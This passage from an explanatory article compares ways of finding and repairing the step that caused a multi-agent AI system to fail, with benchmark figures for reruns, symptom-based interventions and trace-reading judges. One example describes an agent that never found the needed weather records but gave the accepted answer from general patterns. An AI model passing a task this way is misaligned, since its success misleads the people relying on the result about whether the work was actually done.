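| Complete rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Complete rerun after the system reviews its failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
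| Complete rerun after a separate critic reviews the answer | 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervention at a step with a visible symptom | 1 | 20.1% |

About 4% of failed tasks succeeded after a review, but slightly more succeeded when the task was simply run again (first row), so these results give no reason to credit the reviews. In one unguided rerun, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. It never found the weather records and relied on general historical patterns, so it gave the accepted answer of 30% without fixing the original problem.

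In the most successful method, fixed rules and a language model look for symptoms such as a broken constraint or a repeated action. SymTrace then restores the run up to the suspicious step, and the agent receives an instruction suited to the symptom. The method had only one attempt, so extra attempts can't explain its advantage over complete reruns. The comparison with intervening at a random step controls for any benefit of replaying the run and restarting it partway through.

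The symptom-based method differs from the random one in both the choice of step and the guidance the agent receives. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. A factorial test would add symptom-based guidance at random steps and general guidance at suspicious steps. The search for symptoms also requires model calls that the random method doesn't need, so the two methods may use different amounts of computation even with the same number of attempts.

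### Naming the guilty step from the trace

Another approach is to give a language model the trace and ask which step caused the failure. This needs no rerun, but published accuracy is low. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best existing method found the decisive step in 17.1% of cases on Who&When, a set of 184 failures with human labels. Shah reports about 14% on the same benchmark. On TRAIL, a set of 118 traces, the best models reached a joint accuracy of 18.3%.

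Ma and colleagues' own method reached up to 36.2%. It builds a causal model from features of the recorded steps and uses it to estimate what would have happened if a step had gone better. That estimate is still an inference from logs, and it depends on the causal model being right. These figures are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

A judge that reads only the trace can easily mistake a symptom for a cause. For example, if an earlier agent gives a search agent too narrow a query, the search agent may report that it found nothing. The judge could then blame the report, where the failure becomes visible, instead of the query that needs fixing.

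The benchmarks also measure agreement with people, who may disagree about the decisive step. In the study by Luan and colleagues, three trained annotators independently chose the earliest step that someone could usefully correct. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of the failures, and at least two did in 95.9%. Unclear labels therefore can't fully explain a judge's low score, but the labels don't measure cause directly either.

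Shah's successes on artificial processes and the judges' scores on real traces aren't comparable, because nobody in these studies tested both approaches on the same failures. An engineer can also combine the two approaches by having a judge suggest a few suspicious steps, then using her reruns to test those.

Even a repair that reliably works doesn't prove that the step where it was applied caused the failure. Suppose the refund agent misreads the purchase date early in a run and pays the wrong amount later. An instruction to check the date again just before payment might prevent the wrong payment in nearly every rerun. This would be good evidence that the check works at that point, even though the agent misread the date several steps earlier.
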